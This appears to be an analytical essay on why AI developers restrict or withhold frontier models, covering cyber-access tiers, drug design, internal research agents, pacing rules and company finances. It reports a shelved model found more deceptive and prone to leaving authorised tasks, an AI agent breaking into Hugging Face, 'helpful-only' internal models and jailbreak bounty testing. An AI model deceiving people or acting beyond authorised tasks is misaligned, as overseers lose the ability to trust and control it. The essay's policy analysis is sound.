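OpenAI started from the other end. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April and then relaxed the safeguards for people who could show that they defended computer systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Any customer can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
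- Verified defenders can use the same model with fewer refusals, for example to analyse malware or test a patch.
- A smaller group can preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also help with authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. These users face stronger identity checks and closer monitoring.

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The standard model refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

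OpenAI was therefore restricting who could use an ability that its public model already had, while Anthropic in April was restricting access to the model itself. An accountant could use GPT-5.5 in full for general work but gained nothing from Mythos Preview, although it was also Anthropic's best model for such work. Verification also gives access to small defenders whom no company would think to invite. But an attacker might pass the checks with a false identity or steal a verified user's account, and monitoring gets harder as a developer admits more users.

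By October Anthropic's programme looked much like OpenAI's. Axios reported in June that, under the earlier system, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours large companies with good connections. An application form with published criteria gives a small security firm a better chance, but the developer still decides who gets access. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few frontier providers, partly because access and prices can change, and recommend also using open-weight models.

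### Biology, drug discovery and finance

Biology fits the argument for withholding better than cybersecurity does. Anthropic reports that its protein-design staff used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, the model chose where on a protein a drug should attach, ran the design software and recovered from its own mistakes without human help. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins, and the company was investigating them further. Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so for a time Anthropic was using a drug-design ability that it would not sell to the public.

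Anthropic had a safety reason for this. It had tested Mythos-class models on the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did, and Anthropic worried that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. It planned to give a small number of life-science researchers access, and by November organisations could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

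Anthropic's handling of the nine promising candidates would be better evidence of its motive than the filter itself. If it developed them into drugs while denying competing drug companies access to the model, it would be using the model's capabilities for its own advantage. If it published them or let approved companies run the same process, the restriction would look more like a precaution.

Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology company. Having specialists in-house lets a developer earn more from using a capability advantage itself, which makes keeping it private more attractive. But the same specialists could help Anthropic build better tools for its customers, so the purchase doesn't show which of the two it plans to do.

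A developer could also take a share of what its customers earn from their discoveries. Suppose a drug company spends $50,000 on tokens to find a molecule that eventually earns $1 billion. Under metered pricing, the developer receives only that $50,000, or 0.005% of the drug's earnings, while a 2% share would pay it $20 million. Like the royalties in the licensing example, a share gives the developer a reason to admit many drug companies instead of one. The exception is when several companies pursue the same target, because only one can win the patent. A developer might therefore promise each customer exclusive use of the model for a particular target and still sell it to everyone for other work. However, the developer would wait years to be paid, because most of a drug's earnings come after clinical trials.

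Anthropic released Fable 5's financial skills to everyone. The model had the highest score of any model on a test of senior-level financial reasoning, and the trading firm IMC reported that it did extremely well on almost all of the firm's trading-analysis tests. None of Fable's classifiers blocks financial questions. Anthropic would have held these skills back if it had wanted to protect a trading edge. However, tests of analysis don't measure trading profits, and a developer could sell a model that is good at analysis while keeping a better forecasting model for itself.

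### Telling the motives apart

A restricted release can serve several purposes at once. It can reduce misuse, make distillation harder, save computing power and raise the value of access. These motives lead to different choices about whom to admit and what to do next:

| Motive | Who gets in | Terms | What happens to findings | When access widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing misuse | Defenders with the most to protect, even if they compete | Limits on use and monitoring | Software makers get them quickly | When safeguards work or patches are out |
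| Preventing distillation | Almost anyone except rival developers | Logging and limits on bulk use | Makes little difference | When the developer can detect copying |
| Saving computing power | Whoever pays most, or everyone up to a limit | High prices or quotas | Makes little difference | When more chips arrive |
| Raising the value of access | Few buyers in each industry | Exclusivity, high fees or a share of profits | Partners keep them secret | When rivals match the model |

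The list of Glasswing partners is weak evidence that the developer was trying to sell exclusive access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete in computer security, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing. A developer selling exclusive access would have asked these competitors to bid against each other. Google also trains its own frontier models, so a developer worried mainly about distillation would have had a reason to leave it out.

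The prices support the same conclusion. The restricted Mythos 5 cost the same as the public Fable 5, and the two 5.2 models also share a price, so Anthropic charged no premium for the unfiltered version. The high April price is harder to interpret, because a large model costs more to run and the company was giving away up to $100 million of usage, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. Giving away usage is also a common way to win customers.

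Anthropic reported flaws to the people who could fix them, which destroyed the flaws' value as secrets. Companies that sell security products can still gain from early access to the model by using it to improve those products. Even if Anthropic restricted the release to prevent misuse, early access would benefit its partners and put their excluded competitors at a disadvantage.

The timing of Fable's release gives mixed evidence about whether Anthropic was trying to profit from scarcity. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it released Fable a week later. A company that wanted to profit from scarcity would have waited longer. But in the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it called its safeguards robust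 enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from treating the model as too disruptive for the public to selling a version of it.

Outside testing supports part of the change. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to break a system, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test. Either the safeguards improved very late or Anthropic's earlier statement was too strong.

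Computing power was scarce. In June Anthropic included Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately for it until the company had more capacity. But Anthropic could ration Fable by price and quota without choosing its customers. A shortage may have made a small launch convenient in April, but it does not explain why Anthropic picked operators of critical software.

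In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the independent developer Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution justified. He cited Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in which Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview built 181. He also quoted open-source maintainers who had recently seen AI-generated bug reports go from mostly worthless to mostly genuine.

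Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is more suspicious, because Anthropic's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for its business. Anthropic now stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose data it had promised not to store. It says it needs the data to detect attacks and will not train on it. Stratechery notes that no third party holds the data, and expects Anthropic to train on it eventually because it is so valuable.

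Fable's limits on AI development are the hardest to explain as protection against misuse. At launch, Anthropic made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. The model's published safety report described these limits, as Stratechery notes, but Anthropic did not plan to tell users when their requests were affected. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it began openly routing such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers would build dangerous models faster without matching safeguards, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would impose the same limits. One way to tell these motives apart would be to see whether Anthropic exempts rivals whose safeguards are as good as its own.

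Stratechery also predicted that Anthropic would restrict direct access to its models while building more products of its own. The Cyber Verification Program partly matches this prediction. Security firms can use Mythos on a client's behalf, and some can build it into tightly limited products, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a client prompt the model freely. Anthropic's own Claude Security does not go through this approval process. The rule has a safety rationale, because misuse is harder to monitor when requests come through another company's product, but it also protects Anthropic from resellers.

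The evidence best supports misuse prevention as the main reason for the cybersecurity restrictions, with scarce computing power and fear of distillation as likely secondary reasons. There is little support for the idea that Anthropic was selling scarcity. For the limits on AI development, the safety and commercial motives are much harder to separate.

### When a model fails its alignment tests

OpenAI gave a different reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said Astra fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

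These faults would also reduce the model's value in private use. A trading firm would not want a model that misreports its positions or makes unapproved trades, and outside partners would have the same worry. A failed alignment test is therefore a less convenient pretext for keeping a model for private use than a claim that the model is too powerful, because the failure implies that the model is a worse tool for everyone.

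Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also left OpenAI without a new flagship for several weeks while competitors kept selling theirs. OpenAI then released a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, which would have defeated the purpose if it had been trying to keep a profitable edge. Its stated reason is therefore plausible. It would be less plausible if evidence showed that a few partners had used GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, that OpenAI had used it in a business of its own, or that its test results were no worse than those of models OpenAI had released.

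### Whom does withholding delay?

Even a sincere safety restriction can do harm if it delays the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. A developer already has a model that can help both attackers and defenders, and three groups want its abilities:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign competitor.
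- Opportunistic attackers have few resources and will mostly act only if access is easy.
- Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer maintainers, who often lack the money, expertise or legal freedom to use those alternatives.

If sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ_S, and defenders at a constant yearly rate λ_D, their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.70, attackers wait about 13 months and defenders about 17. Whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders get.

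The benefit of release to each group depends on how likely it is to have found a substitute anyway. If the model is worth q to a group, release raises that group's expected capability at time t by

q · e^(−λt).

If q = 1 for everyone, release adds more after one year for defenders (0.50) than for sophisticated attackers (0.39), but it adds the most for opportunistic attackers (nearly 1), who would almost never find a substitute. If the three groups had equal weight, release would do more good than harm only if a unit of capability prevented more than about 2.8 times as much harm in defenders' hands as it caused in attackers' hands. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much damage they can do.

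Defenders can also get the model first, as in Glasswing. This helps only if they turn access into working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the chosen defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The table applies this formula to two values of each rate that Commey uses.

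| Average time for defenders to deploy protection | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | 2-month head start | 6-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 32% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 25% | 37% | 38% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 7% | 18% | 26% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 6% | 10% | 11% |

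A longer head start does little for slow defenders when attackers move quickly. In the table's last row, even an unlimited head start would work only 11% of the time. Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws is therefore a more serious problem than the length of its head start. Anthropic forecast that others would catch up in 6 to 12 months, which falls between the two attacker speeds in the table.

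Commey then compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. With the illustrative values, a head start of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate open weights with safeguards came first in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and immediate open weights with few restrictions in 7%.

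Those percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access won 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38% when it was in the highest. Restriction works best when it stops many opportunistic attackers, when sophisticated attackers have few alternatives, and when the admitted defenders protect much of the software that everyone else uses.

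The model fits the Mythos releases imperfectly. Its controlled-access policy covers any AI model that stays on the developer's computers, so it can't be used to rank a release limited to selected partners, like Glasswing, against a filtered public service, like Fable. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a strong open-weight release could give both a substitute on the same day.

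Safeguards can block defenders too. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Running the model themselves also kept the evidence in-house. Commey recommends that organisations likely to face such attacks prepare a model they can run themselves beforehand, or agree emergency access with a provider.

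The release policy a developer prefers is a poor guide to what is best for society, because its own interests may lead it to restrict a model too much or too little. Controlled access brings the developer revenue and customer data but leaves other people with weaker defences. A company may also publish a model to undercut a competitor or set an industry standard, and leave others to deal with the misuse.

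### Secrecy and measurement

The public can't easily check what a restricted model does. Outside researchers who doubted the Mythos findings had to work from the examples Anthropic published, which were presumably among the most impressive. Partners decide how much to disclose about their results. Commey argues that without records of who received access, how long repairs took and how much software the repairs protected, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that protected no one.

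However, publishing everything at once would be dangerous. Attackers can learn where to look from a detailed account of an unpatched flaw, and Anthropic says it can't yet describe its partners' findings in full without putting users at risk. The usual practice is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Opening the model to everyone in April would also have let attackers use it to search for flaws. CyberScoop reports that the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders were already "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

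Some kinds of measurement don't require open access. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on many unpatched vulnerabilities. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct the document from the code or find another document with the same code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. This prevents the company from backdating discoveries, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the model produced or what the search cost.

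Independent testers can fill part of that gap. AISI tested Mythos Preview under restricted access and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic also supported two academic benchmarks for exploit building, which outsiders can use to compare models. These tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting. To find out whether restricted access made software safer, researchers would also need the partners' repair records, including those from partners that found many flaws but fixed few.

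## Keeping the best models for AI research

Developers have more reason to keep help with AI development to themselves, as Anthropic partly did by limiting it in Claude Fable 5, than to keep a trading method or a stock of exploits. A model that is good at AI research speeds up work on the next model, which may be even better at research. Developers can also use it immediately, because they already have the researchers, code, data and computers. They don't need to hire traders, win over regulators or wait for clinical trials.

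A developer that sells such a model may also speed up its competitors, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out. Google's engineers use a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, that the company keeps for its own staff. In-house models can also do more than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can let its own model read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

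### A lead over a few rivals

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both progress at the same pace. The leader then gets a private model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, the leader does what would have taken 18 months at the old pace while the rival does 12 months of work, so the gap grows from three months of work to nine. If the rival gets the model too, both do 18 months of work in the year and the gap stays at three, but the rival can now close it in two months. When everyone speeds up by a factor g, a lead of L months shrinks to L/g months.

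Sharing the model therefore hurts the leader if its profit comes from having the best model on the market. But if customers pay for what a model can do, regardless of what other models are on sale, both developers could earn more from faster research, and V(n) could rise when the leader shares the model.

Only a few companies could turn research help into a competing frontier model. A hospital or law firm using the same model doesn't reduce the developer's lead, so the developer has a reason to exclude its rivals but not the public. The developer could also sell a version that refuses to help with AI research. Anthropic estimated that its limits on Fable would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, which suggests a developer can keep nearly all its ordinary business this way.

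Research skill is hard to separate from programming skill, though, and customers pay a lot for programming. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a frontier developer who thinks a model that excels at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research. A filter that blocks requests to design a training system can't easily block the many smaller programming jobs that go into one.

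### What the same chip could earn

A chip can't run experiments while it is processing customers' queries. Another interviewed researcher, who used to work at a frontier developer, illustrated the trade-off by saying that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1,000,000 of AI researchers' pay.

If a developer sells access at twice what the computing power costs, that $100,000 of computing power would bring in $200,000 from customers. On the researcher's figures, using it for research would be worth five times as much. At these prices, research is worth more than selling access as long as each dollar of computing power replaces more than two dollars of pay.

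The ten-to-one ratio holds only if agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) do the work as well as the people they replace, after counting the time staff spend checking it, and if the developer would otherwise have paid $1,000,000 for that work. A company that already has enough programmers might not have. But a researcher's pay may understate what the work is worth to a company in a close race. The ratio also treats labour as the scarce input, although more agents will mean more experiments, which need chips of their own.

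Even if the ratio is right for the first $100,000, it won't hold for all of the developer's computing power. If each doubling of research computing halves the value of the next dollar spent on it, the ratio falls from ten to two once research uses five times as much computing power as it did at the start. After that, customers are the better use. The trade-off is therefore a reason to ration a model, which a developer can do by raising the price. If a customer offered $1,000,000 for $100,000 worth of computing power, the developer would gain as much by selling as by doing the research. A developer that refused to sell at any price would need another reason, such as the harm from helping a rival.

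Developers can also rent more chips, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. While chips are available, a developer can serve another customer by paying to rent more, without stopping any research. The trade-off between serving customers and doing research is greatest when chips are scarce.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of where chips go when a developer frees them. On 7 August 2026 the company tightened security around its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a type of training, fell by 59.2% on Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% on other models. The rise offset about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's researchers had evidently found other experiments worth running. But a week is a short time to move chips from training to serving customers,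 so this doesn't show that research was the more valuable use.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI developers, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on the narrower question of whether developers would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

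The table shows in how many interviews each reason came up.

| Reasons to keep the models internal | Interviews | Reasons to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of competitors | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Stopping the capability from spreading | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Customers' specialist knowledge | 4 |
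| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so these counts don't show how many people took each side. One PhD student expected a compromise in which developers keep a large model private and sell cheaper models that they have distilled from it. The student's reasons were that the large model would be uneconomical to release and easy for others to distil. A researcher at a frontier developer thought that the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such a system to itself.

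One argument for selling a model is that developers know much less than their customers about every field except AI, so they gain more by selling it than by keeping it private. This is a good reason to sell to drug companies, but it doesn't apply to AI research, where the developer is the specialist.

The interviews are more useful as a list of arguments than as a forecast, because the sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. Only seven of the 25 worked at a frontier developer at the time. Even with a random sample of 20, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true figure from about 27% to 73%. A single author devised the categories of reasons, and Claude sorted the answers about release.

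### How much research agents already do

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's figures for October.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
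|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agents' eight-hour workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The growth in spending fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. The success rates are estimates. Researchers also gave agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March, so any change in the rates may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

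These figures allow a rough check on the ten-to-one ratio. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the median researcher uses $600,000 worth of agents a year. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months with frontier agents. If that means six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each of the six gains two-thirds of a colleague's output. At list prices, then, agents that do the work of one researcher cost about $900,000 a year.

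OpenAI would gain by using those tokens itself, instead of selling them, only if a researcher's work is worth more than $900,000 a year. If the computing power costs half the list price, the ten-to-one ratio would hold only for a researcher who costs $4.5 million a year. So the true ratio for the median researcher is probably well below ten. But this estimate rests on people's opinions about a hypothetical trade and leaves out what the company gains by pulling ahead of its rivals.

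Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)).

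METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated a larger effect after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Progress on well-defined tasks may also overstate progress in general.

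METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information before publication, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company sells a model that can help with research but keeps private what it has learned about using one for research. That knowledge may be worth more to a rival than the model, since rivals have comparable models.

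### Where agents still need people

Agents are much better at some parts of research than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's September report adds that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention.

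The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". The study sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Fifteen participants in Field and colleagues' study made a similar distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that these two were at least partly right. Models can do highly original work when a program can check every step, but no program can check whether a new training method will work at full scale, and finding out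 takes chips and time.

Checking is a burden even in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one of the arguments.

For now, a private model saves a developer a lot of labour, but the developer still depends on its best people to choose the direction of research. A rival with equally good people and a slightly weaker model may not fall far behind. The incentive to keep a model private will grow if agents also become better than people at choosing experiments.

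### From first internal use to release

Developers have always used their models before the public could. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements.

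Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. The public waited another nine weeks for Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, so the whole gap was at least 15 weeks. Two cases with different starting points aren't enough to tell whether the gaps are getting longer. But even a gap of constant length matters more as research speeds up. At 1.9 times the old pace, seven months now bring as much progress as 13 months used to.

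A gap of this kind is not in itself evidence of withholding, because testing a model and fixing any faults take time. But researchers can use the model to build the next one while their colleagues are still testing it, so even an honest testing period gives the developer a head start. The clearest sign of withholding for advantage would be a model that passed its tests and stayed private, or that the developer released only when a rival caught up. Heavy use of the model in capabilities research throughout the gap would be a weaker sign.

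### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that would partly separate testing a new model from gaining a private advantage from it. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

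Such a rule would take two weeks from a developer that wants a research advantage without harming one that wants time only for testing. But two weeks is short. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from the day staff first had it, Anthropic would still have had at least four weeks of private research use before the announcement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes legal speed limits for all frontier developers, starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because a developer that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

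Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of these waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model from the AI Futures Project. He works at this forecasting group, which wants a much longer slowdown. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier.

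Amodei announced a second delay in the same essay. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and to protect its parameters from theft. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

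Lifland's group estimates that this changes when dangerous capabilities arrive by only two to three days, although it thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If Anthropic's researchers respond as OpenAI's did in August, they will quickly find other experiments to run on the idle chips.

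## Revenue, rivals and open models as limits on withholding

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because Anthropic's rivals are only months behind. That gap also limits how much a developer can earn by keeping a model private, because the advantage ends once a rival releases an equally good one. Until then, the developer gives up sales, and some of the customers it turns away may never come back.

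### A model of the timing

Suppose a developer gains v a month from having a model to itself and forgoes r a month in profit on sales. Each month there is a probability h that a rival matches the model, which ends the edge, and the developer then releases the model too. The lead lasts 1/h months on average, so h is 1/12 for an expected lead of 12 months and 1/3 for an expected lead of three. If the developer discounts later income at a rate of i a month, withholding is worth

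(v − r)/(h + i).

On this formula alone, the length of the lead doesn't affect the decision. Withholding pays whenever v is greater than r, and a longer lead only makes the gain larger. Length starts to matter when withholding has a cost that is the same for a short lead as for a long one, such as the loss of customers who leave for good. If those customers are worth L in total, withholding pays only when

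(v − r)/(h + i) > L.

The table uses invented figures: v is $300 million, r is $100 million, L is $600 million and i is 1%.

| | 12-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead after discounting | 10.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Gain from exclusive use | $3,214 million | $874 million |
| Forgone sales | $1,071 million | $291 million |
| Customers lost for good | $600 million | $600 million |
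| Net result | +$1,543 million | −$17 million |
| Net result if private use takes three months to set up | +$732 million | −$640 million |

Discounting matters much less than losing customers. The last row assumes that the developer must withhold the model while it builds, for example, a trading business. A lead expected to last three months has only a 30% chance of outlasting this set-up period, compared with 77% for a lead expected to last 12 months. To break even after the delay, the developer would have to earn more than $1 billion a month with the three-month lead, or $209 million a month with the 12-month lead.

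These lead lengths are averages. When h is 1/12, half of all leads end within eight months. The real risk of losing a lead also varies from month to month, since rivals release models at intervals and a developer may hear that a release is coming.

### Developers' finances

Frontier developers now sell so much that keeping a model private could lose them a lot of revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If keeping its best model private cost it 10% of that, it would need to make about $565 million a month from private use to make up the loss, which is 17% of Jane Street's average monthly trading revenue in 2025. If it lost 30%, it would need to make about half of Jane Street's trading revenue.

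Anthropic would save little on computing by selling less. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require payments for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the company's revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments. These customers could leave quickly while Anthropic still owed these payments, although it could use some of the idle chips for research.

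Still, Anthropic has enough cash for a bad year. It must pay about $70 billion of its spending commitments before September 2027, according to The Straits Times. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. It could afford to try withholding, but it doesn't need trading profits to survive.

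OpenAI has less room to withhold its models. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second, but that the adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $13 billion. Losses on this scale support the claim that developers need more money than sales bring in. However, a company that needs cash soon should discount later income more heavily. Withholding would reduce OpenAI's sales immediately, while a trading business was still getting started.

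In February OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Advertising depends on a large audience, which gives OpenAI another reason to keep its public models good.

Shareholders are also likely to prefer sales. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that the offer price valued Anthropic at more than $1.4 trillion. That is about 17 times its annual sales at October's rate of $81 billion. The shares opened 34% above the offer price on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors pay such multiples because they expect sales to last and grow. A billion dollars of trading profit that a rival could end within months might add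 little more than a billion to the company's value, while losing a billion dollars of annual sales could reduce it by much more. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing, which it expects in 2027, so a drop in sales would come at a bad time.

However, October's annualized revenue may overstate what Anthropic would lose. The company multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can inflate the annual figure (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Anthropic also warned investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

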